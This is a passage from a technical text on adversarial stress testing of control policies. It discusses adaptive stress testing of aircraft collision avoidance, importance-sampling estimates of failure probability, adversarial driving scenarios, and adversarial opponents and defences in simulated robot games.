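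Which method looks more robust can depend on the test. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah, RARL and the herd both scored 0.76 when random noise disturbed their actions, but against the worst fresh adversary, RARL scored 0.19 and the herd 0.52.

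## Likely failures and worst failures

A newly trained adversary may defeat a policy with pushes that the policy will never encounter in use or with ones it will encounter every week, and the score is the same either way. To judge whether a failure matters, a developer has to ask whether it is representative, which can mean two different things.

A failure found by the adversary may be likely in use, or it may reveal a weakness that also appears with other attackers, in other policies or under ordinary conditions. A failure can have one of these properties without the other.

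### Two senses of "representative"

Suppose a delivery robot works on a street where a cyclist runs into it every few weeks, hard enough to knock over any machine of its size. These falls are likely, but no policy could prevent them, so they aren't evidence of a flaw in the robot's policy. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from driving, in which an oncoming car swerves into our lane at the last moment.

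Their own experiments with prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close, produced the opposite case. In some simulated encounters between three aircraft, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three pilots then had to follow the same climb rate, so the aircraft kept getting closer without gaining any vertical separation. This failure is very rare, but it happens because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and the development teams of both ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, were working on the problem.

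Trained networks share failures to varying degrees. A walking robot may misplace its feet on a common type of carpet that a network trained from another random seed handles without trouble. Ordinary conditions expose this flaw, and the robot's owner needs to fix it, but the owner learns little about other robots from it.

Five tests help to separate representative failures from quirks:

| Test | What the developer does | How the result can mislead |
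|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | Estimates how often disturbances that cause the failure occur in use | The estimate depends on a model of the disturbances |
| Random disturbances | Replaces the adversary with random disturbances of the same size | A real weakness may need a pattern that chance rarely produces |
| Transfer | Replays the disturbances against separately trained policies | Weak policies fail at almost anything, and policies from one simulator may share its errors |
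| Reproduction | Has people repeat the attack, or repeats it on hardware | The copy may be too clumsy to work |
| Recurrence after repair | Retrains the policy on the failure, then attacks it again | The new adversary may simply search badly |

The first test concerns how likely a failure is, and the last three mainly concern whether it is shared. Random disturbances are relevant to both. A quirk should fail every test, but failing one test does not make a failure a quirk. The three-aircraft problem, for example, would fail the first two tests without being a quirk. Later sections report how attacks in simulated games, in Go and on real walking robots do on these tests.

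### Rewarding the adversary for likely disturbances

The adversaries in earlier sections mostly had a force limit and no reason to prefer common disturbances to rare ones. Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X, supplies a reason. The adversary attacks a fixed victim and searches for the most likely path to failure. With $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for its probability density in state $s_t$, the objective is

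$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the path ending in failure.}$$

The search has four steps:

1. The developer defines failure and writes down the density $p$, using measurements or expert judgement.
2. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances, and the adversary receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as its reward.
3. If the episode ends in failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus. If it ends without one, the adversary loses points in proportion to how far the victim was from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.
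4. A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the total reward over many episodes, and the developer keeps the failing path with the highest total.

The logarithm turns the product of densities into a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximize. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe episode. Otherwise the adversary would score highest by applying the most likely disturbances without causing a failure.

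For example, suppose an episode lasts 40 steps and the pushes are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. If $x_t$ is the push in standard deviations, a path lies

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{40} x_t^2$$

log units below the most likely path, which has no pushes at all. Suppose also that the robot falls under either of two sequences. Ten pushes of three standard deviations, with nothing in between, lie $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ units below the most likely path. Forty pushes of one standard deviation lie only $40 \times 1/2 = 20$ units below it. The adversary therefore prefers the forty small pushes, whose density is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times higher. An adversary limited only to pushes of three standard deviations or less would have no preference. (Rewarding the adversary for using little force also favours small pushes, as a later section describes,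 but needs no probability model.)

### Near-collisions between simulated aircraft

Lee and colleagues started 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model learned from radar data covering all US airspace. By choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, the adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction, so every command was one that the model could have produced by chance. Using seeds also let the researchers test ACAS X as a black box, since they had only the compiled program. Simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

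In a near-collision, two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. With 2,000 search iterations per encounter, the adversary found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found one in 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time.

The 18 per cent figure is the search's success rate, and it is far higher than the risk of flying. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters from the same model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.00017, about a thousand times lower.

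In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued an instruction but before the pilots responded. The aircraft told to climb was then below the other one, so obeying brought them closer together. Other failures required stranger behaviour, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard against the instruction for the whole delay before complying.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the adversary for making one collision-avoidance system fail while the other succeeded. They searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept ten paths from each position. ACAS X alone failed in 28 paths from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed in 39 paths from 22. This agrees with large random simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall. The method searches for weaknesses that the two systems do not share, which is useful for checking whether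 an upgrade has introduced new ones.

### Why the most likely path is not a probability

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that some failure will occur. Adaptive stress testing performs the second. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But the bound applies to each path separately, so it does not give the total probability of failure, which also depends on how many failing paths the system has. There may be very many or very few.

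Two robots can have the same most likely failure but very different failure rates. Suppose each robot receives 40 pushes per episode, measured in standard deviations, with pushes to the right counted as positive. The first robot falls whenever the pushes add up to at least 40. The second falls only if every push is between 1 and 1.2. For both, the most likely failure is 40 pushes of exactly one standard deviation to the right. The first falls about once in 8 billion episodes, while the second has a chance of falling below $10^{-54}$ per episode because every push must be within that narrow range.

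The density of a path can also make an unlikely pattern look ordinary. Forty pushes to the right, each of one standard deviation, have a log density 20 below the peak, which is also the average for forty random pushes. But the chance that forty independent random pushes all go to the right is about one in a trillion.

Lee and colleagues treat their path densities only as relative measures of likelihood. Even relative comparisons require care when encounters differ in length. One near-collision occurred after 36 seconds and another after 48. Each extra second multiplies the density by further factors whose size depends on the units of measurement, so using feet instead of metres could change which path ranks higher.

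The failure probability adds up all the failing paths, weighted by their densities. With $\tau$ for a whole path, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write it as

$$\mu = \int p(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\,d\tau ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a failing path and 0 for a safe one. They note that methods such as adaptive stress testing tend to converge on a single failure, as does *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). An adversary that keeps producing one type of fall gives a poor estimate of this sum.

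### Correcting for the adversary's choices

Importance sampling can recover the failure probability from episodes in which an adversary chose the disturbances. The adversary has to choose at random, from a known density $q$. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less often it would have happened naturally:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} .$$

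If the adversary makes a particular failure 1,000 times as common as it would be in use, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

If the adversary draws the first robot's pushes from a Gaussian with the same spread but a mean one standard deviation to the right, the robot falls in half of all episodes. An episode whose pushes add up to $S$ has weight $e^{20-S}$, so a fall at $S = 40$ counts as about 2 billionths of a fall, and a fall at $S = 45$ counts much less. The weights of the falls, averaged over all episodes, give the correct probability, about 1.3 in 10 billion. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error is about 3 per cent of the answer, whereas random testing would take 8 billion episodes on average to produce one fall.

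The estimate is unbiased only if $q$ is positive wherever a natural failure is possible. A deterministic adversary breaks this condition. Even an adversary that satisfies it can produce a misleading estimate from a finite number of episodes. If the robot falls to the left as easily as to the right, its true failure probability is twice the probability of a fall to the right. But an adversary that pushes to the right would essentially never produce a fall to the left, so 10,000 episodes would give only the probability of a fall to the right, with a small standard error.

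Delecki and colleagues train a random adversary to cover every type of failure in proportion to its natural probability. It chooses each disturbance according to the current state. In their example, a pendulum fails if it leans too far either way. The trained adversary pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning and so produces both types of fall, while 200 random episodes produce none. Long episodes are difficult even with a good adversary, because the variance of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities.

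### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The adversary that Uesato and colleagues built uses its failure predictor to choose only the start of each episode, so it doesn't need to choose a long sequence of disturbances. Besides the humanoids, they tested agents that drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the adversary to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

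The car's starting condition was the shape of its track, described by 12 numbers, and the humanoid's was a standing pose. In each round, the adversary drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the same distribution as random testing, then ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. Random testing could therefore also have found any failure the adversary found.

The savings are measured in episodes and exclude the candidates that the predictor rejected. A median of 33 humanoid episodes requires scoring about 330,000 poses, which is more than the 110,000 that random testing would have needed to run. The method saves time because scoring a pose is much faster than simulating it.

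The designers chose the distributions. They took the humanoid's poses from 100,000 runs of a separately trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and all runs that ended in a fall. This left about 60 million poses that a successful controller had passed through. They generated the driving tracks from randomly placed waypoints. Both distributions are natural for the simulated tasks, but neither comes from measurements of a robot or car in use.

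Uesato and colleagues also estimated failure rates by importance sampling. They accepted each candidate $x$ with probability $f(x)^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the predicted chance of failure, and proved that $\alpha = 1/2$ is best when the predictions are correct. For example, the algorithm would accept a pose with a predicted chance of 0.04 with probability 0.2, and one with a predicted chance of 0.0001 with probability 0.01. It would therefore run the first pose 20 times as often and give each of its failures a twentieth of the weight.

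| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer episodes to find one failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Fewer episodes to estimate the failure rate | 14 times | 34 times |

The second row is for estimating the true rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence. On the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The reduction is much smaller than for a search because a search needs to find only one fall, while an estimate of the rate has to cover every type of fall.

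The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Its success suggests that many starting conditions remain hard throughout training, so at least the versions of one agent share these weaknesses. The method does not test whether agents trained from other random seeds share them. If the final agent had developed a new type of failure, the predictor could score it as safe, and a limited sample would then usually underestimate the risk.

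### The likelihood model is a guess

All of these methods need a distribution of natural disturbances, which no one knows exactly. This distribution is least certain in the tails, where measurements are few and most failures of a good controller occur.

A small change in the tail of the disturbance distribution can reverse the adversary's preference. Suppose the 40 pushes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The log density of a path is then $\sqrt{2}\sum_t |x_t|$ below the peak, where $x_t$ is the push at step $t$ in standard deviations. This gap is 42.4 for ten pushes of three standard deviations and 56.6 for forty pushes of one. The adversary therefore prefers the ten large pushes, whose density is about 1.4 million times higher. Choosing between the two distributions requires data on large pushes, which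 are rare.

Developers can also make this choice without intending to. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. In place of log-likelihood, they penalized each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. This penalty totals 30 for the ten large pushes and 40 for the forty small ones, so it ranks them in the opposite order from a Gaussian model. They also drew the starting conditions uniformly from fixed ranges, which makes a pedestrian standing still as likely as one walking at a normal pace.

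More data helps, but a model built from a large body of data can still overestimate how likely a failure is. Lee and colleagues used a model built from extensive radar data, and their adversary still found near-collisions in which one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. They judged these "even more rare than our model predicts". The simulator left out the effect of the early traffic alert that makes real pilots less likely to make such blunders. For road traffic, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded journeys, and so miss much of the variety in human driving.

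One reply is that a developer who leaves out the likelihood model is still guessing which disturbances are likely. A force limit treats every push below it as equally acceptable and every push above it as impossible, which is a cruder assumption than a Gaussian. The developer can at least compare an explicit model with measurements. If new measurements change the model, the developer can recompute the importance weights without running new episodes, because the natural density appears only in the numerator. This works as long as the adversary's episodes cover the failures that have become more probable.

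A developer can also repeat the search under several plausible models of the disturbances. A failure that ranks high under both a Gaussian and a Laplace model deserves more attention than a failure that ranks high under only one of them. Some failures are worth fixing even if their probability is unknown, such as the three-aircraft problem, which had an identifiable cause that the developers could address.

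Errors in the simulator's physics need a separate check. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for failures in a fast, low-fidelity simulator and then try to reproduce them in a more accurate one. The adversary first trains from a point near the end of the failing path, and then from progressively earlier points. It can replace the original disturbances if others work better. If it finds no failure from five successive starting points, the algorithm discards the candidate as an error of the low-fidelity simulator.

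In one driving test, the coarse simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. Reproducing its failure in the accurate simulator took 2,840 steps, compared with 46,800 for a search from scratch, but finding the failure had first taken 57,200 steps in the coarse simulator. This procedure can remove quirks of the coarse simulator but can't correct errors in a likelihood model that both simulators share.

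These replies support using a likelihood model to rank failures and to set aside absurd ones. They give much less support to an estimate such as one failure in 8 billion episodes, because that estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the distribution's tail.

### Critical, avoidable and plausible

Recent work on driving tests tries to balance how close a scenario comes to causing a crash against how plausible it is. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that a test has to push the car to its limits, but a test that is too harsh will reject a sound system. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL, producing attacking cars that leave the mapped road.

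In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off. They trained a model on recorded traffic to predict which of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate each driver will choose next. At each step, the attacking car is limited to the $n$ most probable actions and takes the one that brings it closest to the tested car, unless a second network predicts that this would make a crash unavoidable.

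The first test counted collisions while the tested car replayed its recorded path without reacting. The second counted how often a planner driving the car avoided a crash. The last column shows how much the attacker's speeds differ from recorded speeds, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Actions allowed per step | Collisions without reaction | Planner avoids a crash | Difference in speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
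| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 76% | 87% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 79% | 82% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 81% | 80% | 0.52 |

Increasing the number of actions from 10 to 20 made the attacks far more critical and barely reduced their realism, but a further increase to 50 added few collisions and made the speeds much less realistic. A rival method, Adv-BMT, caused collisions in 92 per cent of scenarios, but the planner avoided a crash in only 32 per cent. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of Adv-BMT's collisions were unavoidable. That conclusion is too strong, because a better planner might have avoided more of them.

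The limit on actions applies to each step separately, so an attacker that takes the twentieth most probable action every time stays within the limit, even though the whole sequence may be extremely improbable. Cui and colleagues also note that traffic models underrepresent dangerous events because the recordings contain so few of them.

Another approach is to generate many scenarios and discard the bad ones. *CriticalScenes* (2026) attempted 1,060 critical interactions, and 979 gave feasible paths for the attacking vehicle. It selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 passed a final check of geometry and image quality, which included visual inspection. These checks remove scenarios that look wrong but do not estimate how often the remaining ones occur.

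*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets crashes that the tested car could have avoided. The adversary is rewarded for putting the car at risk, but when the car physically has too little room to brake or steer clear, the adversary's objective switches to restoring that room. This rules out unavoidable failures, like the cyclist's collision with the delivery robot, but an avoidable crash may still involve a manoeuvre that no real driver would make.

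Ruan and colleagues also tested transfer by generating 100 left-turn scenarios against one driving system, Autopilot, and replaying them on six others. Autopilot crashed in 11 per cent of them. Two systems with more advanced planners crashed in 15 and 16 per cent, so the scenarios were at least as hard for them as for Autopilot. The other four crashed in 57 to 88 per cent, but these rates are harder to interpret because three of the four systems receive only four numbers as input, including a single signal for whether a vehicle is in front, and might crash often in ordinary traffic too. Replaying ordinary left turns would have shown how much the adversary raised the crash rates.

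Finally, they retrained a car on the generated scenarios. Its collision rate on routes held out from retraining fell from 85 to 7 per cent, which suggests that it learned more than how to avoid the particular crashes it had practised on. But the test used a fixed pool of scenarios, and they did not train a new adversary against the retrained car, so it is unknown whether similar crashes would recur.

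## Opponents that defeat a fixed policy in simulated robot games

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained against a fixed victim in a shared environment. Like the attacking cars in the driving tests, it can act only through its own legal moves. It can't rewrite the victim's sensor readings or apply a force to the victim's torso without contact, but it can move its own body, which the victim sees and may run into. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such opponents against simulated robots in four competitive games.

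### Freezing the victim

Pinto and colleagues froze the protagonist only during the adversary's turns, whereas Gleave and colleagues freeze the victim for the whole of the adversary's training. With $\mu$ for the victim's policy, $a$ for its action and $b$ for the adversary's action, the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

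If a victim with a fixed policy steps left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 in some state, the adversary's move in that state has one result 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time, just as it could in a simulator with random outcomes. The game is therefore an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is the best response to the victim. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the two agents can't cycle through counter-strategies, although the search can still settle on a poor solution. The adversary needs many practice games against the victim but doesn't need the victim's network weights.

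The victim learns nothing during the attack, so the attack is a test rather than a training method. A high score is weak evidence of the adversary's general skill. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against a victim that always plays rock. The adversary learns to play paper every time, and would lose every game if the victim switched to scissors.

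Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a policy once they have validated it. Freezing the policy prevents retraining from introducing new faults, but it also lets an attacker target a policy that stays the same.

### A blocker that never stands up

The four games run in the MuJoCo simulator:

| Game | Rules | Victims |
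|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | A humanoid kicker tries to score against a humanoid goalkeeper | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | A humanoid runner tries to cross a line, and a blocker tries to stop it | 1 |
| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids each try to stay standing until the other has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | 4 |

Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims in earlier work by self-play, in which agents practise against older versions of their opponents. That training took 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of a game if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew.

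In You Shall Not Pass, the best of five adversaries won 86 per cent of 1,000 games, while the runner's normal opponent won 47 per cent. The adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground.

In Sumo Humans, falling over loses the game, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than normal opponents did. Adversaries did badly in Sumo Ants.

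Self-play did not prevent this, although it had seemed likely to because it already trains each agent against an opponent that is trying to win. The runner and its normal opponent had not reached an equilibrium. If they had, no blocker could have won more than 47 per cent of games.

### Why the runner falls

The adversary's postures are unlike anything the victims met in training, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would defeat them. They used opponents that moved at random or not at all, which won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass. The runner therefore copes with unfamiliar opponents in general but fails against the particular postures that the adversary learned. Random and motionless opponents also won less than 1 per cent of sumo games, but that is weaker evidence because an opponent that collapses in sumo loses at once.

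In Kick and Defend, they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games. The kicker often fails to score even against a goalkeeper that does nothing, so only wins beyond that level can be credited to the adversary.

The adversary might also win by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner without retraining either player. They replaced the adversary's position in the runner's observations with constant values typical of the start of a game.

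| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A blinded runner does worse against a normal blocker but is almost completely protected from the adversary. This rules out physical obstruction and general skill as explanations, since neither depends on what the runner sees. The adversary wins by presenting observations to which the runner's network responds badly. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore the extra information.

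Gleave and colleagues then recorded the activations of 128 units in the victims' networks during play and fitted a statistical model to those recorded against one normal opponent. Activations under attack were the least likely according to this model, but those against a random opponent were only slightly more likely. Since the runner beats a random opponent almost every time, unusual activations can't by themselves explain why it falls under attack. They would also be unreliable for detecting attacks, because in Sumo Humans other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those against the random one.

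The last experiment concerned the size of the input the adversary controls. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in a humanoid's observations but only 15 in an ant's, and adversaries won far less often with ants. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a larger input makes a victim easier to attack. However, the two bodies also differ in stability, and Bui and colleagues point out that victims in Sumo Ants can easily draw by dropping to the ground.

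In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested attacks in their version of Simple Push, a game in which two agents move on a plane and compete over a target whose location only one of them knows. The attacks failed in the basic game. They succeeded when each agent could also send one of 50 tokens to the other at each step, even though the tokens don't affect movement or reward and an optimal player would ignore them. With only 10 tokens, the attacks failed. The tendency to be confused by irrelevant input seems to be widespread, though the messages that confuse a particular network may well be specific to it.

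### Retraining removes one attack and exposes another

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by training it against the adversary that beat it. They did this in two ways, and both cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner trained against the adversary in some episodes and the normal blocker in others kept more of that ability, but the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before the retraining.

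The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, so retraining had protected the runners only from the adversary they were retrained against. The new adversaries used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runners.

The first failure has most of the features of a quirk. Random opponents don't reproduce it, it disappears when the runner can't see its opponent, and retraining removes it. Gleave and colleagues had only one runner, so they could not test whether the same postures would defeat a separately trained one.

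Tripping depends more on mechanics. A runner that falls over a body on the floor may also fall over a box or a kerb, which it could meet without any adversary. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the flaw existed before the retraining. Tripping is therefore a better candidate for a shared weakness, but the evidence is still weak because the retrained runners are closely related to the original.

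The first adversary found an easy way to win, which may have kept it from finding others. After retraining removed that weakness, the same search found a failure with a clearer physical cause. If this pattern holds in general, repeated retraining could remove quirks and leave the failures that matter more, but one round in one game isn't enough to establish that.

### Stronger attacks on the same games

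Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, dropped the assumption that the game is zero-sum. Their adversary maximizes its own return minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game this difference is just twice the adversary's return, so the change matters only when the two rewards don't cancel out, for example when both players lose points for a draw. Bui and colleagues added an imitator, a network that learns to predict the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. They compared the methods against the original victims:

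| Game | Normal opponent wins | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The 2019 attack won 56 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass in these experiments, compared with 86 per cent in the original paper. Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries, which may explain part of the gap. In Sumo Ants, the newer adversaries rarely won, but they won or drew about 80 per cent of games.

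Bui and colleagues also blinded the adversaries to the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, blinding cut the normal blocker's win rate from 38 to 1 per cent, but the 2019 adversary still won 48 per cent of games and the 2021 one 65 per cent. These adversaries apparently react very little to the runner and can win with a nearly fixed routine on the ground. Bui and colleagues say their own adversary succeeds when blinded because of its imitator, but the two older methods also did well in this game without one. The imitator's contribution is clearer in Sumo Humans, where their blinded adversary won 66 per cent of games and those from the older methods won at most 1 per cent.

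An attacker may also see only part of the game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) attacks teams of trained predators that chase faster prey in two dimensions. The adversary controls the prey, and each prey may fail to see some of the predators. SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators and switches between these policies during play. Some of these situations are rare, so it also shares experience between similar ones.

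With three predators and two prey, and a 25 per cent chance that a prey would fail to see each predator, the predators made a catch in 58 per cent of episodes. The rate was 90 per cent against prey that followed a simple hand-written rule and 78 per cent against prey using an ordinary frozen-victim attack. Even prey that saw no predators reduced the rate to 64 per cent.

However, the prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at full speed and stayed there. This is a reasonable plan for a faster animal, so part of the drop may reflect good evasion rather than a flaw in the predators. Hand-written predators caught these prey 31 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the rule-following prey. The plan may therefore exploit something specific to trained predators, but the hand-written ones caught prey so rarely that the comparison is hard to interpret.

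Ma and colleagues found no reliable defence. Five rounds of retraining did not stop the attack. Choosing the victim's policy from a collection changed the attack's effect by less than 0.3 per cent when the attacker could train against the whole collection. When the attacker could train against only a third of it, the effect usually fell, by up to 43 per cent, but it rose in a few settings.

Attacks of this kind reveal little if the players are supposed to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which every victim scored zero because the adversary refused to collect coins, which no partner could have prevented. Its method requires the adversary to play in a way that makes sense with at least one partner. In Overcooked, a game about two cooks sharing a kitchen, such an adversary reduced a policy's reward to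 4.6, compared with 240 when the policy played with a copy of itself. This failure is more informative because the adversary could not cause it by plain sabotage.

### Defences against an adversary not yet trained

To make a policy harder to exploit, Czempin and Gleave trained the protagonist against a population of opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues had already done this with disturbance agents, but Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent as much training as the protagonist. They measured how long a new adversary had to train before it started to win. In Laser Tag, a game on a grid, victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million on average.

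Training a defender against a population of 80 opponents nearly doubled the training an adversary needed to beat it, but took 81 times as much computation. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these defenders too. In Simple Push, two opponents worked as well as 16, perhaps because that game offers only a few distinct strategies. The computation needed for the defence seems to depend on how many distinct strategies a game allows.

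Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, introduced a disturbance budget for opponents. They applied the probabilistic scheme of Tessler and colleagues, so the attacker controls the opponent on a random fraction $\epsilon$ of steps and the opponent follows its normal policy on the rest. When $\epsilon = 1$, this is the same as the 2019 attack. A smaller $\epsilon$ keeps the opponent closer to normal play, so the victim's failures are more likely to resemble those in an ordinary game. In simulated sumo, an attacker controlling 20 per cent of steps matched the win rate of an unrestricted attacker while changing the victim's observations much less.

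Liu and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the attacker can lower the victim's return by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound is very loose for long games. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and the bound already reaches 100 when the attacker controls one step in 200.

Their defence follows the same training schedule as Zhang and colleagues' repair for linear systems, in which the victim takes one small step each time the attacker reaches its best response. The victim's average exploitability comes within $\delta$ of its lowest possible value after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\delta^2$, so halving $\delta$ takes four times as many iterations. A version that needs less computation lets both agents take single steps but makes the attacker's steps much larger. The proofs assume that the policy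 stores a separate probability for every action in every state, but the networks that control walking robots do not store probabilities this way.

Liu and colleagues tested the cheaper version with networks on multi-legged sumo robots, by training new attackers against the finished victims. The table gives the attacker's score, with a draw counted as half a win:

| Victim's training | Attacker controls 30% of steps | 70% | 100% |
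|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Defence for 30% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Defence for 100% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The defence designed for full control reduced the attacker's 90 per cent score to an even contest. It protected slightly less well against the weakest attacker than the defence designed for that attacker, so preparing for the worst case has a small drawback here.

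Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed *PATROL*, another provable defence for two-player games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that PATROL requires two agents with opposed rewards, so it does not cover attacks through neutral third parties.

### A safety filter inside the game

Many of the defeats above are falls, which suggests preventing falls separately from the policy, whose main task would then be winning. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) takes this approach in a game for two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, which is attributed to whichever robot was closing in faster.

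Their method, S2C, first trains a safety filter against an adversary, as a later section explains. It then trains the playing policies in a simulator that includes the filter. When a policy proposes a dangerous action, the simulator executes the filter's correction, and the policy learns from the result. The robot uses the same filter when it plays.

The theory assumes a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one. Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game with such filters is also an equilibrium of the original game among players restricted to safe policies. Suppose a player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter would not alter that policy's actions, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, which therefore would not have been in equilibrium. The result does not cover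 reckless opponents or a learned filter that makes mistakes.

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other ways of training for safety, each with and without the same filter added afterwards:

| Training | Wins | Wins, filter added later | Safe episodes | Safe episodes, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | – | 90.0% | – |
| End episode at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
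| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter to an already trained policy made it safer but barely changed how often it won. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter lowered the best rival method's win rate from 68 to 46 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies were trained without the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to override. A policy that trains with the filter can learn to avoid such actions.

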